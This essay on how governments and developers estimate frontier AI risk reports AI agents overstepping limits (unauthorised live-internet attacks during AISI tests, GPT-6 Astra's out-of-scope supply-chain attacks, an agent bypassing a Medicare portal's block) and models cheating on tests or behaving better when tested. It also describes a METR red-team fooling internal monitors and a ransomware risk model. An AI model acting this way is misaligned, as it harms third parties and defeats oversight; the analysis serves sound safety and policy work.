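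Before August 2026, Britain gained more access to frontier models through developers' consent than the EU did through legislation. Britain's AISI and the predecessor of the US body CAISI jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release in 2024. In May 2026, The Decoder reported that, apart from Anthropic's selected partners, only AISI had been able to test the company's Mythos model directly. However, an institute has a reason not to upset a company that can deny it access.

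Developers cannot refuse government testing once they publish a model's weights, because anyone can then download and run the model. AISI and CAISI jointly tested the open-weight Chinese model Kimi K3 and found that it trailed the leading closed American models in hacking ability.

A government that wants to produce its own evidence also needs somewhere safe to do it, because testing dangerous models can cause harm. AISI ran one hacking challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 of those runs AI agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. AISI contained the incident about an hour after discovering it, and ran its latest tests of Astra without internet access.

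### What AISI's cyber tests measured

In April 2026, AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, the version of Mythos that Anthropic had given to selected partners. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73 percent of the time on isolated, expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025.

AISI also gave Mythos Preview a simulated company network to take over. The attack involved 32 steps, which AISI estimated would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. But AISI had told the model to attack and given it access to the network, nobody was defending the network, and the model was not penalized for doing things that would set off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least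 small, weakly defended networks by itself, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

AISI then spent five months building a harder test, called Zero Energy, with help from the security company SpecterOps and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). Its network had much stronger protection, and AISI had not deliberately left any way in. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would crack it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

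On December 1, AISI reported that two models had solved its hardest cybersecurity simulation. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it finished, and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in all 12, as Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The typical successful run cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

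The samples are small, so three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate from 7 to 65 percent, and 11 in 11 with any rate above about 72 percent. The rates also depend on how much computing AISI pays for. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the spending limit, so AISI treats such results as a lower bound on what a model can do. Raw success counts can also mislead, because AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability tests.

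A second team could check these results by running the same model on a similar network, but it couldn't use such a test to check an estimate of the yearly chance that someone uses the model to shut down a hospital.

### From a success rate to a probability of harm

To estimate how many serious cyberattacks a year would not happen without a particular model, a government would need at least the five figures below. The values are invented, and the two columns show how far apart two reasonable guesses might be.

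| What the government needs to know | Low guess | High guess |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that people attempt with the model each year | 100 | 1,000 |
| Share that get past the developer's safeguards | 2% | 20% |
| Share of those that get into the target's network | 5% | 50% |
| Share of those that take over the network despite its defenders | 10% | 80% |
| Share of takeovers that cause serious harm that would not otherwise have happened | 1% | 20% |
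| Serious extra attacks per year | 0.0001 | 16 |

The low estimate is one attack in 10,000 years and the high estimate is 16 a year, 160,000 times as many. The true rate is unlikely to be at either extreme, because all five guesses would have to be wrong in the same direction.

AISI's tests mainly help to estimate the fourth row, and only partly. The Zero Energy network had automated protection but no security staff watching it, and AISI had to leave one standard Windows defence switched off for technical reasons. Peter Haigh, a deputy technology chief at the NCSC, said the results don't "provide evidence that a model could evade a capable security operations team", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. Even if AISI tested the models against real defenders and found the exact value for the fourth row, the two totals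 would still differ by a factor of 20,000.

The other rows need different evidence:

- AISI didn't study who might attack, how many of them there are or what they want.
- It tested the models with their safeguards disabled. OpenAI replied that AISI had used a pre-release version and that the public one has stricter protections, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. How often those protections stop a determined criminal is a separate question.
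- A setup error gave the models more access to the network than AISI intended, so the December test doesn't show how often an attacker would get in from outside.
- The models' goal was control of part of a network. Whether an attacker then steals files, demands a ransom or cuts off a public service depends on the attacker and the victim.
- AISI didn't measure how much the models would help a human attacker, so nobody can use these results to subtract the attacks that would have happened anyway.

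The test network was small, had no real users and none of the old equipment most companies have, and didn't use the cloud services most organisations rely on. These differences might make it easier or harder to attack than a real network, so it isn't clear which way they bias the result. Haigh thought it might be more secure than many real networks.

The table also covers only people who misuse a model. Estimating the risk that a model attacks somebody without being told to, as Mythos 5 did during AISI's testing, would take a separate calculation. It would have to start from how often people give such models internet access and how often the models then exceed their instructions.

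### Limits that aren't risk thresholds

No public body in the EU, Britain or the United States appears to have published a probability that a particular frontier model will cause serious harm, or to have set a numerical risk threshold for such models.

The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations, a threshold based on computing rather than the probability of harm. A California law of 2025 defines a catastrophic risk partly by its size, such as death or serious injury to more than 50 people in a single incident, but sets no limit on the yearly chance of such an incident.

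The British government also gave no figure for the increase in cyber risk when it responded to the Zero Energy results. The NCSC told organisations to treat any analysis of their cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as out of date. The prime minister, who had seen the findings before AISI published them, said it was time to draw a clear line to keep people in control of AI, TRT Haber reported.

This caution is defensible, because if AISI published a figure based on something like the table above, readers would probably remember the figure and forget the range. But without a figure, a minister who wants to set a limit has only the capability results to base it on. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while the previous model never succeeded, and nobody can say whether the danger to the public rose by 10 percent or tenfold.

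### Where OpenAI and AISI agreed

OpenAI's system card (safety report) for GPT-6 Astra rated the model's hacking ability "Critical", the highest level in the company's safety framework. A model qualifies if, for example, it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a broad goal. Zero Energy tested something very close to this, because AISI gave the models only an objective and they worked out their own methods. OpenAI had also called Astra a significant advance on GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed every AISI run.

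OpenAI's rating in September and the government's test in December support the same conclusion, though neither shows how far Astra's ability extends. Irregular, a security company that tested Astra for the system card, saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

This agreement is weaker evidence of OpenAI's honesty than it might seem, because an AI developer that reports impressive abilities is also advertising its product. A bank, by contrast, gains nothing by telling its supervisor that its loans are risky. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, suggested that industry warnings about AI wiping out humanity could be partly marketing, cash.ch reported. She added that a company shouldn't sell a system it thinks is very dangerous. A Critical rating does burden OpenAI, because its framework then requires stronger safeguards. The incentive to report low risk should be stronger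 when a developer assesses whether those safeguards are good enough or whether the model obeys its instructions.

### Where they disagreed

OpenAI found that Astra obeys limits better than Sol does, and AISI found the opposite. OpenAI's system card describes Astra as better than Sol at "staying within its authorized scope". In a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, OpenAI's reviewing system raised 34 flags for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour by Astra and 73 for Sol, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. That is about one flag per 1,600 tasks for Astra and one per 740 for Sol.

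On September 28, AISI published results from a test in which Astra did much worse. The models had to carry out a security test inside a simulation, with limits on what they could attack. AISI counted how often they went outside those limits and completed a supply-chain attack, which plants harmful code in software that other people use. Astra did so in 29.2 percent of runs, Sol in 6.3 percent and the older GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). AISI then rewrote the instructions to state explicitly that the models could attack only the listed local systems, and Astra still occasionally attacked others.

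OpenAI and AISI tested different situations, so these results don't show that OpenAI made its figures look better than they were. OpenAI looked at ordinary coding work, where a model has little reason to attack anyone, while AISI built a situation in which breaking the rules could help. AISI also switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. AISI's main reservation was that the models may have noticed they were in a simulation and behaved differently as a result. A week after releasing Astra, OpenAI had added a warning to the system card that an absence of failures in its tests doesn't establish that the model is reliable elsewhere.

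The NRC and reactor owners disagreed in a similar way. Their risk estimates were close for a plant in normal condition but far apart for particular faults. A developer can truthfully report that its new model misbehaves less on average, even if it misbehaves more in the few situations where misbehavior matters most. Anyone who read only OpenAI's summary would have thought Astra was the safer of the two models in this respect.

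To combine the two results into an estimate of risk, a regulator would need to know how often customers put Astra in situations like the one AISI built. OpenAI could find this out much more easily than AISI because it runs the service. A government test can reveal a problem that isn't visible in the company's average, but the regulator would still need the company's data to tell how common the problem is.

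### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI was training its models to answer questions about Australian health data and public spending. When the site blocked the agent's request for information, the agent bypassed the restriction and opened files that weren't public, according to BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal*. The site held aggregated statistics, and officials don't believe the agent reached anyone's personal medical records.

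OpenAI noticed in August that its agent had hacked an Australian Medicare portal. It told the Australian government on September 10 by messaging a general inbox at the agency that runs the portal. The public heard about it later that month, when *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported the government's announcement. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained about the delay to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026), which drew on officials' emails and texts, reported delays by the government as well.

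The government learned of a break-in at its own website more than two months after it happened, and only because the company responsible reported it. Services Australia runs the website, so it was in a better position than most victims to notice. A regulator counting such incidents across thousands of private websites would depend even more on developers' reports.

That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic both privately told the European Commission about hacking incidents involving their models before the news became public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The AI Act now requires developers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents. A similar duty in Australia could have shortened the wait between OpenAI's discovery in August and its message in September. That wait lasted somewhere between 10 days and about six weeks.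 The duty would not have helped in the weeks before the discovery, when OpenAI hadn't noticed either.

Undisclosed incidents also weaken a government's tests, because testers use past incidents to decide what to look for. After its September tests of Astra, AISI called information from earlier incidents "a valuable tool for assessing model behaviour", Help Net Security reported. The Australian government didn't know about the Medicare break-in until September 10, so it could not have passed on information about it before then.

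## Company risk reports and outside reviewers in frontier AI

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, publishes ratings of the catastrophic risk from its own AI. The first report was a trial in October 2025. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk of harmful independent action by the company's models as "very low, but not fully negligible". Since February 2026, Anthropic has aimed to publish a wider report every three to six months. It asked METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, to review some of these ratings. METR agreed with the ratings it reviewed but found the evidence for one of them inadequate.

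### How Anthropic reaches a rating

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, covers four kinds of catastrophic risk and focuses on Claude Opus 4.6, then the company's most capable released model.

| Risk | Anthropic's rating in February 2026 |
|---|---|
| Sabotage by a model with access to an organisation's systems | Very low but not negligible |
| AI automating research, so that technology advances dangerously fast | Very low |
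| Known kinds of chemical and biological weapons | Very low but not negligible |
| New kinds of chemical and biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

The blogger thezvi (2026) points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that no strict definition separates a risk rating of "very low" from "low" or "medium". One reader could take "very low" to mean 1 in 1,000 a year and another 1 in a million, and both could accept the same rating. A regulator with a numerical risk threshold couldn't tell from the rating whether a model met it.

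For sabotage, Anthropic describes eight ways a model could make a later catastrophe more likely, such as planting weaknesses in code or copying itself off the company's computers. For each, it judges how often the model would have to misbehave and how difficult the hardest actions would be. It then rates each obstacle as strong, moderate or weak.

One way a model could cause a catastrophe is by sandbagging, or deliberately doing poor work on safety research. Each act would be easy, but the model would have to do it very often. Anthropic found no sign of such a tendency in its tests and counts this as a strong obstacle. It considers monitoring a weak obstacle because a model could do bad work without writing down its reasons. It also argues that sandbagging would be unlikely to more than quadruple the time an experiment takes.

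Nuclear engineers break down a reactor accident in a similar way, but they give each branch a probability and multiply the probabilities. Anthropic has no such rule for combining its judgments. It concludes from one strong obstacle and three weak ones that sandbagging is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. A reader who thinks the strong obstacle is only moderate can't work out how much the rating should change.

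### The survey behind one rating

The rating for automated research rests mainly on a survey of 16 Anthropic employees, because Opus 4.6 had already reached the top of most relevant tests. On the most important question, Anthropic reported that none of the 16 believed the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes several problems with the survey. The lowest probability an employee could choose was "below 50 percent", so the result would have looked the same whether all 16 put the chance at 40 percent or at 1 percent. The survey also told employees that Anthropic would use it to decide whether the model needed a higher level of protection, and a heading above the key question referred to abilities "that we don't expect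 to see in the next 3 months". METR thought this wording might encourage low answers.

Five of the 16 didn't choose the lowest option at first. Three said the model was likely to reach the threshold, and two said it might already be there. Anthropic contacted those five and then reported that nobody believed the model met the threshold. But one of them had never directly answered the question, and Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no. METR expected Anthropic to correct this.

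METR saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations, and nothing in them suggested strong pressure. But Anthropic rechecked only the answers that implied high risk. If any of the other 11 employees had misread the question and answered too low, the rechecks would have missed it. The sample was also small. Even if 16 randomly chosen employees had all said no, about one in six of their colleagues could still have disagreed.

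METR also thought the survey set too high a bar. If AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people chose the direction, research could speed up dangerously without the model completely replacing anyone.

METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic's rating of the risk as very low. It relied on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, of the model automating a scientific field. METR (2026) wrote that it "would likely disagree" with the rating based on Anthropic's evidence alone.

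A reviewer with no tests of its own would therefore have had to reject a rating that was probably right or take it on trust. METR's other reason for agreeing, months of safe public use, is of limited help because that evidence doesn't exist when deciding whether to release a model. Public use can also show only that a model lacks an ability people would have noticed, so it is weak evidence about rare disasters.

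### What METR made of the sabotage rating

METR reviewed a version of the sabotage section that included the passages Anthropic removed before publication. It also saw a draft of an internal review and asked the company more than two dozen questions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) accepts the rating of "very low but not negligible" with two main reservations.

Anthropic's Opus 4.6 may recognise an artificial test and behave better in it than it would elsewhere. Anthropic thought the model very unlikely to be capable of hiding bad goals from its tests, while METR, an outside reviewer, was uncertain. In its own tests, METR counted 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for the previous model, although it had looked for cheating slightly differently. Cheating on a coding task is very different from sabotage, but METR thought Anthropic's tests might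 have missed other misbehaviour too. Redwood Research, a group that works on controlling AI systems, later published similar doubts about how reliably Anthropic's tests of a newer model would have detected bad goals.

METR's other reservation was that Anthropic had little evidence of what the model couldn't do and relied largely on the same survey of 16 people. METR thought it was still possible to build tests that would set an upper limit on the abilities of current models, and recommended that Anthropic do so.

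METR also wanted Anthropic to monitor more of what its models do inside the company. In February, Anthropic's automatic monitor covered at least 10 percent of most employees' prompts to its coding tool. By August, one of its monitors covered all the traffic from the most common coding tools when the model reasoned at length, according to details that thezvi quotes. METR may have prompted the change, or Anthropic may have planned it anyway.

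### The terms of the reviews

Anthropic chose METR as its reviewer. METR has said that it doesn't take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though they give it free access to their models. So unlike the auditors hired by factories in Gujarat, it had no fee to lose by being critical. But it did depend on Anthropic for access and information.

Anthropic could also veto publication of METR's reviews while the two organisations were testing the process, though it never did. Their non-disclosure agreement let Anthropic remove sensitive information from the reviews. METR reworded one minor point in the sabotage review, about how Anthropic had trained the model, and changed nothing in the other. Anthropic let METR say publicly that the reviews were under way, so outsiders would at least have noticed if one had never appeared. METR wants to end the general veto.

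Anthropic removed five passages from the public sabotage report, four to protect intellectual property and one for public safety. Only someone who has read the full text can tell whether a deletion hides a weakness in the argument. METR read all five passages and judged that publishing them would harm Anthropic somewhat and add little to the public's understanding of the risk. It thought Anthropic could have published part of one passage, and that another was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property. Anthropic first asked for this kind of check on its trial report (Anthropic, 2025).

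The section on automated research had no deletions for METR to assess, but it relied heavily on evidence that Anthropic hadn't published. METR didn't examine whether Anthropic was right to withhold it.

Anthropic saw METR's criticisms of its sabotage report before the public did and could revise the report in response. After Anthropic revised it, METR dropped two significant objections and six minor ones. METR published both versions of its review, so readers can see what changed.

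METR took about two months to review the automated research section, starting on March 6 and publishing its review on May 8. By then Anthropic had built Mythos Preview, a much more capable model that the review didn't cover. In April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) had rated the new model's risk as very low, but higher than that of earlier models.

### A rating that Anthropic had to correct

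In August 2026, Anthropic said that one of its February risk ratings had been too low. It uses filters to stop its models from helping anyone make biological weapons. For 11 months, until April 2026, these filters didn't run on the platforms where outside contractors chat with the models and rate their answers, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). About 50,000 people had access, and many of the firms that supplied them did little to screen them. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the logs that would have recorded suspicious requests.

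Anthropic later used one of its models to search the 133 million exchanges, and the model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from people whose job was to test the models with harmful requests. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic still raised its February risk rating from very low to low because the report had overlooked these platforms.

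METR hadn't reviewed the February report's sections on chemical and biological weapons. It might have missed the gap anyway, since the Anthropic staff who wrote the report didn't know about it. To find it, a reviewer would have had to list every way people could reach the models and try a harmful request through each. The test would have been easy because a filter that is switched off doesn't block any requests.

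### Whether AI developers understate risk

Researchers could compare thousands of risk estimates from German banks with later defaults. No such record exists for AI catastrophes, so the evidence on developers consists of individual cases, which support conflicting conclusions.

The miscounted survey answer and the overlooked platforms both made the risk look lower than it was. But Anthropic has also erred in the other direction. It reported that Opus 4.6 was much better than earlier models at secretly completing suspicious tasks, then told METR that the experiments were flawed and the model was probably worse at this than reported. These cases look more like mistakes than attempts to mislead.

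It's less clear whether the February report left out a model. Anthropic wrote that it had considered all its models, including those it used only internally, and described Opus 4.6 as its most capable. But it gave its staff access to an early version of Mythos Preview on February 24, apparently the day it published the report. A forum commenter, joanv, asked whether the report should have mentioned that model. Anthropic may have finished its analysis before February 24.

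Anthropic can also change the thresholds, because it writes them. One threshold used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people trying to make new kinds of biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic changed it to cover AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. The company says its models may significantly help people trying to make these weapons but don't meet the new threshold. It would have been much harder to say they didn't meet the old one. The new wording may describe the danger better, but thezvi argues that developers should need much stronger reasons to loosen a threshold when a model is about to cross it.

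The August report also had no outside reviewer. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps to govern Anthropic, can demand an external review but hadn't done so. Anthropic instead gave its Mythos 5 model access to internal documents and had it spend 24 minutes checking the draft for omissions. The model's review criticised the company for deleting its whole account of an incident that was among the most informative about how its models behave. Anthropic called the criticisms fair, but left the account out. In February, METR had been able to tell readers whether the deletions mattered, but no outsider could do so for the August report.

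In August, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment risk (the risk of models pursuing harmful goals of their own) from very low to low, even though it thought its arguments probably still supported "very low". It cited uncertainty after recent incidents in tests of its models' hacking abilities. It had already disclosed three cases in which its models broke into real computer systems during such tests, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). thezvi would rate the overall risk "medium", but gives Anthropic credit for revealing alarming things it could have kept quiet.

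Some decisions have probably been expensive. Wiblin (2026) claims in *How scary is Claude Mythos?* that Anthropic was losing billions in revenue by not releasing Mythos. OpenAI accepted stricter safeguards when it rated GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability as Critical. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says that OpenAI later shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

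The GPT-6.1 decision is better evidence of honesty than the Critical rating, because the rating also advertised Astra's abilities, whereas few customers want a model that ignores its instructions.

A damaging admission is weaker evidence that a developer is honest when the problem would probably have come out anyway. OpenAI's agents had already hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and AISI was testing Astra for the same kind of behaviour. Suppose an honest developer would disclose 90 percent of its serious problems, while one that hides whatever it can would still disclose 50 percent because outsiders would find those. Someone who initially thought the two equally likely should, after one admission, be only 64 percent confident that the developer is honest.

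Anthropic's disclosure about the contractors is more persuasive in this respect, because outsiders had little chance of finding the gap. However, someone outside the company had told Anthropic in April 2026 about a separate security breach on the same platforms.

Developers could also report large, visible problems honestly but understate the risk in smaller judgements, much as the German banks understated risk mainly on new loans, where it was harder to notice.

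### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues want private auditors to check AI developers regularly and propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much an audit can establish. At AAL-1, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can mainly draw conclusions about a particular AI system. Brundage and colleagues consider AAL-1 the best of current practice and recommend it as a minimum for frontier AI.

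At AAL-2, the auditor sees more unpublished information, relies less on the company's statements and examines risks across the whole company, including models it uses only internally. Brundage and colleagues think the leading developers should reach this level soon. An AAL-3 auditor would rely even less on the company's statements. At AAL-4, the auditor could rule out any deception by the company large enough to matter.

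METR's review of the staff survey shows why the higher levels would be useful. METR had to accept Anthropic's summaries of what the five employees said, whereas an AAL-4 auditor would need a way to verify what they said and whether the company had left anything out. But Brundage and colleagues say AAL-3 and AAL-4 aren't yet technically or organisationally possible. So auditors can't yet fully solve the hidden-model problem, in which a company knows the risk is high and reports a more favourable estimate.

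The proposed audits also wouldn't necessarily produce a new risk estimate. Auditors would verify a company's claims about safety and security, and compare its systems and practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. They could choose their own tests instead of repeating the company's. Their findings would lapse when an important assumption stopped being true, so readers of METR's Opus 4.6 reviews would have known not to apply them to Mythos.

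Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors to relying entirely on government because they doubt that governments will have enough expertise and staff or adapt quickly enough. They still want a government-backed body to approve standards and discipline bad auditors. METR has shown that private organisations can already do some of the auditing work, and governments could use the results without first hiring hundreds of specialists.

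A private auditor can't force a company to open its files unless the law gives it that power, and it lacks a government's intelligence about who might misuse a model. If the company pays, the auditor also has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues recognise this conflict of interest and want auditors to disclose their financial ties and wait before taking jobs with the companies they audit. They also call for urgent work on other ways to pay for audits. Several contributors to their paper work for organisations that test or certify products and could gain from new demand for audits, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions.

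Private audits could also weaken the government's expertise, because a regulator that leaves all the technical work to others may lose the staff who can tell a good audit from a bad one.

### Commitments to outside scrutiny

Developers have since promised more outside scrutiny, but an external auditor won't necessarily estimate risk. On September 29, 2026, six technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed a voluntary accord with the White House. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An auditor of internal controls checks whether a company has sound procedures and follows them. It could approve all of them without estimating how likely the company's models are to cause a disaster. The accord also isn't legally enforceable.

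California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish summaries of their own assessments of catastrophic risk and to state how much outside evaluators were involved, but it doesn't require developers to use outside evaluators.

In September, Anthropic said it would let outside evaluators work inside the company. OpenAI promised to do the same, according to the news agency ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Evaluators inside a company could look for problems that its managers hadn't thought to report. Their agreement with the company determines whether they produce a risk estimate or only check that the company follows its own policy.

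A METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic, with access to internal systems, testing the software monitors that look for severe misbehaviour by the company's AI agents. METR (2026) reported in June that the researcher, playing the part of a misbehaving model, disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But a real model would have had to plan the attack in writing, and the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes. METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to beat the monitors. Reading Anthropic's description of the software would not have been enough to establish either the monitors' weaknesses or how hard current models would find it to exploit them.

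METR has also assessed risk itself instead of reviewing a company's rating. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examines the risk of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI starting to operate outside the companies' control. METR says that, except where it notes otherwise, the companies didn't make it withhold anything important to its conclusions. All four took part voluntarily, and the assessment covered only the four weeks to March 16.

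## What a regulator's own AI risk estimate would require

A government that wanted to quantify the risk from an AI model could build on the work of SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management. SaferAI has published risk models that estimate in dollars how much damage criminals and hostile states could do using AI. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) apply it to nine kinds of cyberattack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They warn against using their exact figures for decisions, but a regulator would have to follow much the same steps and would face the same difficulties.

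### From a kind of attack to a yearly loss

An estimator first has to choose which harm to measure. Murray and colleagues measure the harm from cyberattacks in dollars, although some attacks can kill people. They sort attacks by attacker, target and method, and keep those that are realistic and that AI seems likely to help with. The nine they chose range from an amateur altering an invoice to a state stealing missile designs.

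Murray and colleagues' most detailed example is ransomware. In it, a gang of about ten people exploits a flaw in web-facing software at a firm with 75 to 250 employees, copies the firm's data, encrypts the originals and demands money. They first estimate what such attacks would cost without AI by multiplying the number of gangs, the attempts each gang makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the loss from each success.

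They estimate the number of gangs by elimination, starting with an assumed total of about 700 groups that carry out attacks with rented ransomware. Of these, perhaps 200 have the right size and skill, 80 of the 200 go after firms of this size, 32 of the 80 both steal and encrypt data, and 10 of the 32 get in through web-facing software. For attempts per gang, they make three rough calculations, which give 150 a year based on the gang's working hours, 350 based on known successful attacks, and 400 based on the income a gang needs to stay motivated. They settle on 200.

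To estimate the chance that an attack succeeds, they divide it into steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' methods. Each figure below is the chance of completing a step if the previous one succeeded.

| Step | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Getting into the network | 60% |
| Running malicious code | 50% |
| Gaining administrator rights | 70% |
| Finding the important systems | 85% |
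| Spreading to other machines | 65% |
| Gathering data | 90% |
| Staying in contact with the malware | 90% |
| Sending the data out | 85% |
| Encrypting the files | 80% |
| All nine | 6.4% |

A successful attack costs the victim about $0.8 million, mostly for recovery. The yearly loss worldwide is therefore

10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million = $102 million.

Nuclear engineers have failure records for pumps and generators, but hackers rarely reveal their failed attempts, and many victims keep quiet to protect their reputations.

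Murray and colleagues checked their result against known ransom payments. If everyone in the ransomware business earned as much as the members of these ten gangs, ransoms would total about $600 million a year. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, counted $813 million in 2024. This is reassuring, but the check covers only ransoms, which make up just a fifth of the estimated loss. It also doesn't test whether there are really ten gangs, because that number cancels out of the calculation.

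### How much the AI model adds

A regulator assessing an AI model needs to know how much the model would change each of the four numbers. To estimate this, Murray and colleagues use two public sets of hacking tasks, Cybench and BountyBench. They ask experts to re-estimate each number, assuming that an AI system can do every task up to a certain difficulty. A regulator could then test a new AI model on the tasks and read off the estimated loss.

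The tasks aren't a good match for every number in the risk estimate. Neither set of tasks includes anything like negotiating a ransom, so Murray and colleagues link the size of the payment to a set that includes cryptography puzzles. In October 2025, the best results they used were 55 percent on Cybench and 12.5 percent on BountyBench, but if a later AI model can do all the tasks, the regulator can't use them to tell it apart from a better one, and the experts have to start again with harder tasks.

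A regulator could instead measure the effect directly, by having people attempt attacks with and without the AI model. Suppose the model raises the overall chance of success from 6.4 to 7.4 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference that small, testers would need about 10,000 attempts with the model and 10,000 without it.

Testing a single step is much easier. Raising the chance of getting into the network from 60 to 70 percent would increase the overall chance by about as much, and testers could detect that with about 350 attempts in each group. If each attempt takes a day, a team of 12 could finish in about three months. But the participants would have to be roughly as skilled as the criminals, and Murray and colleagues point out that nobody could run a realistic experiment of this kind with elite state hackers.

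A regulator also can't learn from testing how many gangs there are. The number of gangs is the least certain input in the ransomware estimate without AI, with a plausible range of 1 to 40. Murray and colleagues had to rely on public sources, such as American court cases involving two members of the LockBit ransomware network who had each carried out at least 12 attacks. Police and intelligence agencies may know much more. But a better count of gangs wouldn't make the total precise, because all four inputs contribute about equally to the uncertainty.

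### Human and simulated experts

Murray and colleagues invited 43 cybersecurity experts to estimate AI's effect, and nine accepted. For the ransomware attack alone, each expert made 50 estimates, giving a best guess, a low and a high value, a level of confidence and their reasons. The experts then discussed their answers and estimated again. The process takes weeks or months, so Murray and colleagues did it for only one of the nine attacks.

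Some of the experts' disagreements were more about crime than technology. One argument was that AI would bring in few new gangs, because the people who rent out ransomware deal only with those they trust. LockBit, for example, had asked newcomers for a deposit of one bitcoin. Other experts thought newcomers could work alone, using old ransomware that anyone can download. Information from police informants might settle this, but a better test of AI's hacking ability wouldn't.

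For the other eight attacks, Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, simulated five different experts. Both the human and simulated experts estimated the ransomware attack. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 percent of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of gangs, were up to 70 percent lower. The humans' estimate of the increase in total loss could be more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate. Without data on real losses caused by AI, nobody can tell which group was more accurate.

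A regulator that relied on simulated experts would be using one regulated company's product to judge the risk from AI. The regulator would be wise to compare models from several developers, although nothing suggests that Anthropic caused the low estimates.

A regulator may have little choice but to use simulated experts. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), workshop participants thought meaningful estimates required experts who understand both AI and the field at risk, and that such people are rare. They discussed simulated experts as a possible supplement to or replacement for human experts, within the same kind of structured process.

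To combine the estimates, a computer picks an expert at random, draws a value for each input from that expert's range and multiplies the values as before. It does this 100,000 times. The simulated experts' estimates for ransomware gave these yearly losses:

| AI available to the gangs | Low (5th percentile) | Most likely | High (95th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best models of October 2025 | $8.8 million | $103 million | $1.75 billion |
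| A model that can do the hardest tasks | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

In the first row, the high figure is about 200 times the low one. Both figures are total losses, including those the gangs would cause without AI. To find what AI adds, a regulator has to subtract that baseline, which is also very uncertain.

It can even be unclear whether AI raises or lowers losses. For two of the nine attacks, the average loss was lower with the AI of October 2025 than with no AI. The simulated experts thought AI tools might hinder skilled hackers. But their ranges were also narrower than the baseline's, which by itself lowered the average.

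Murray and colleagues assume that attackers can get around a developer's safeguards and that defenders don't improve, and both assumptions raise their risk estimate. But the estimate leaves out entirely new kinds of attack, which lowers it.

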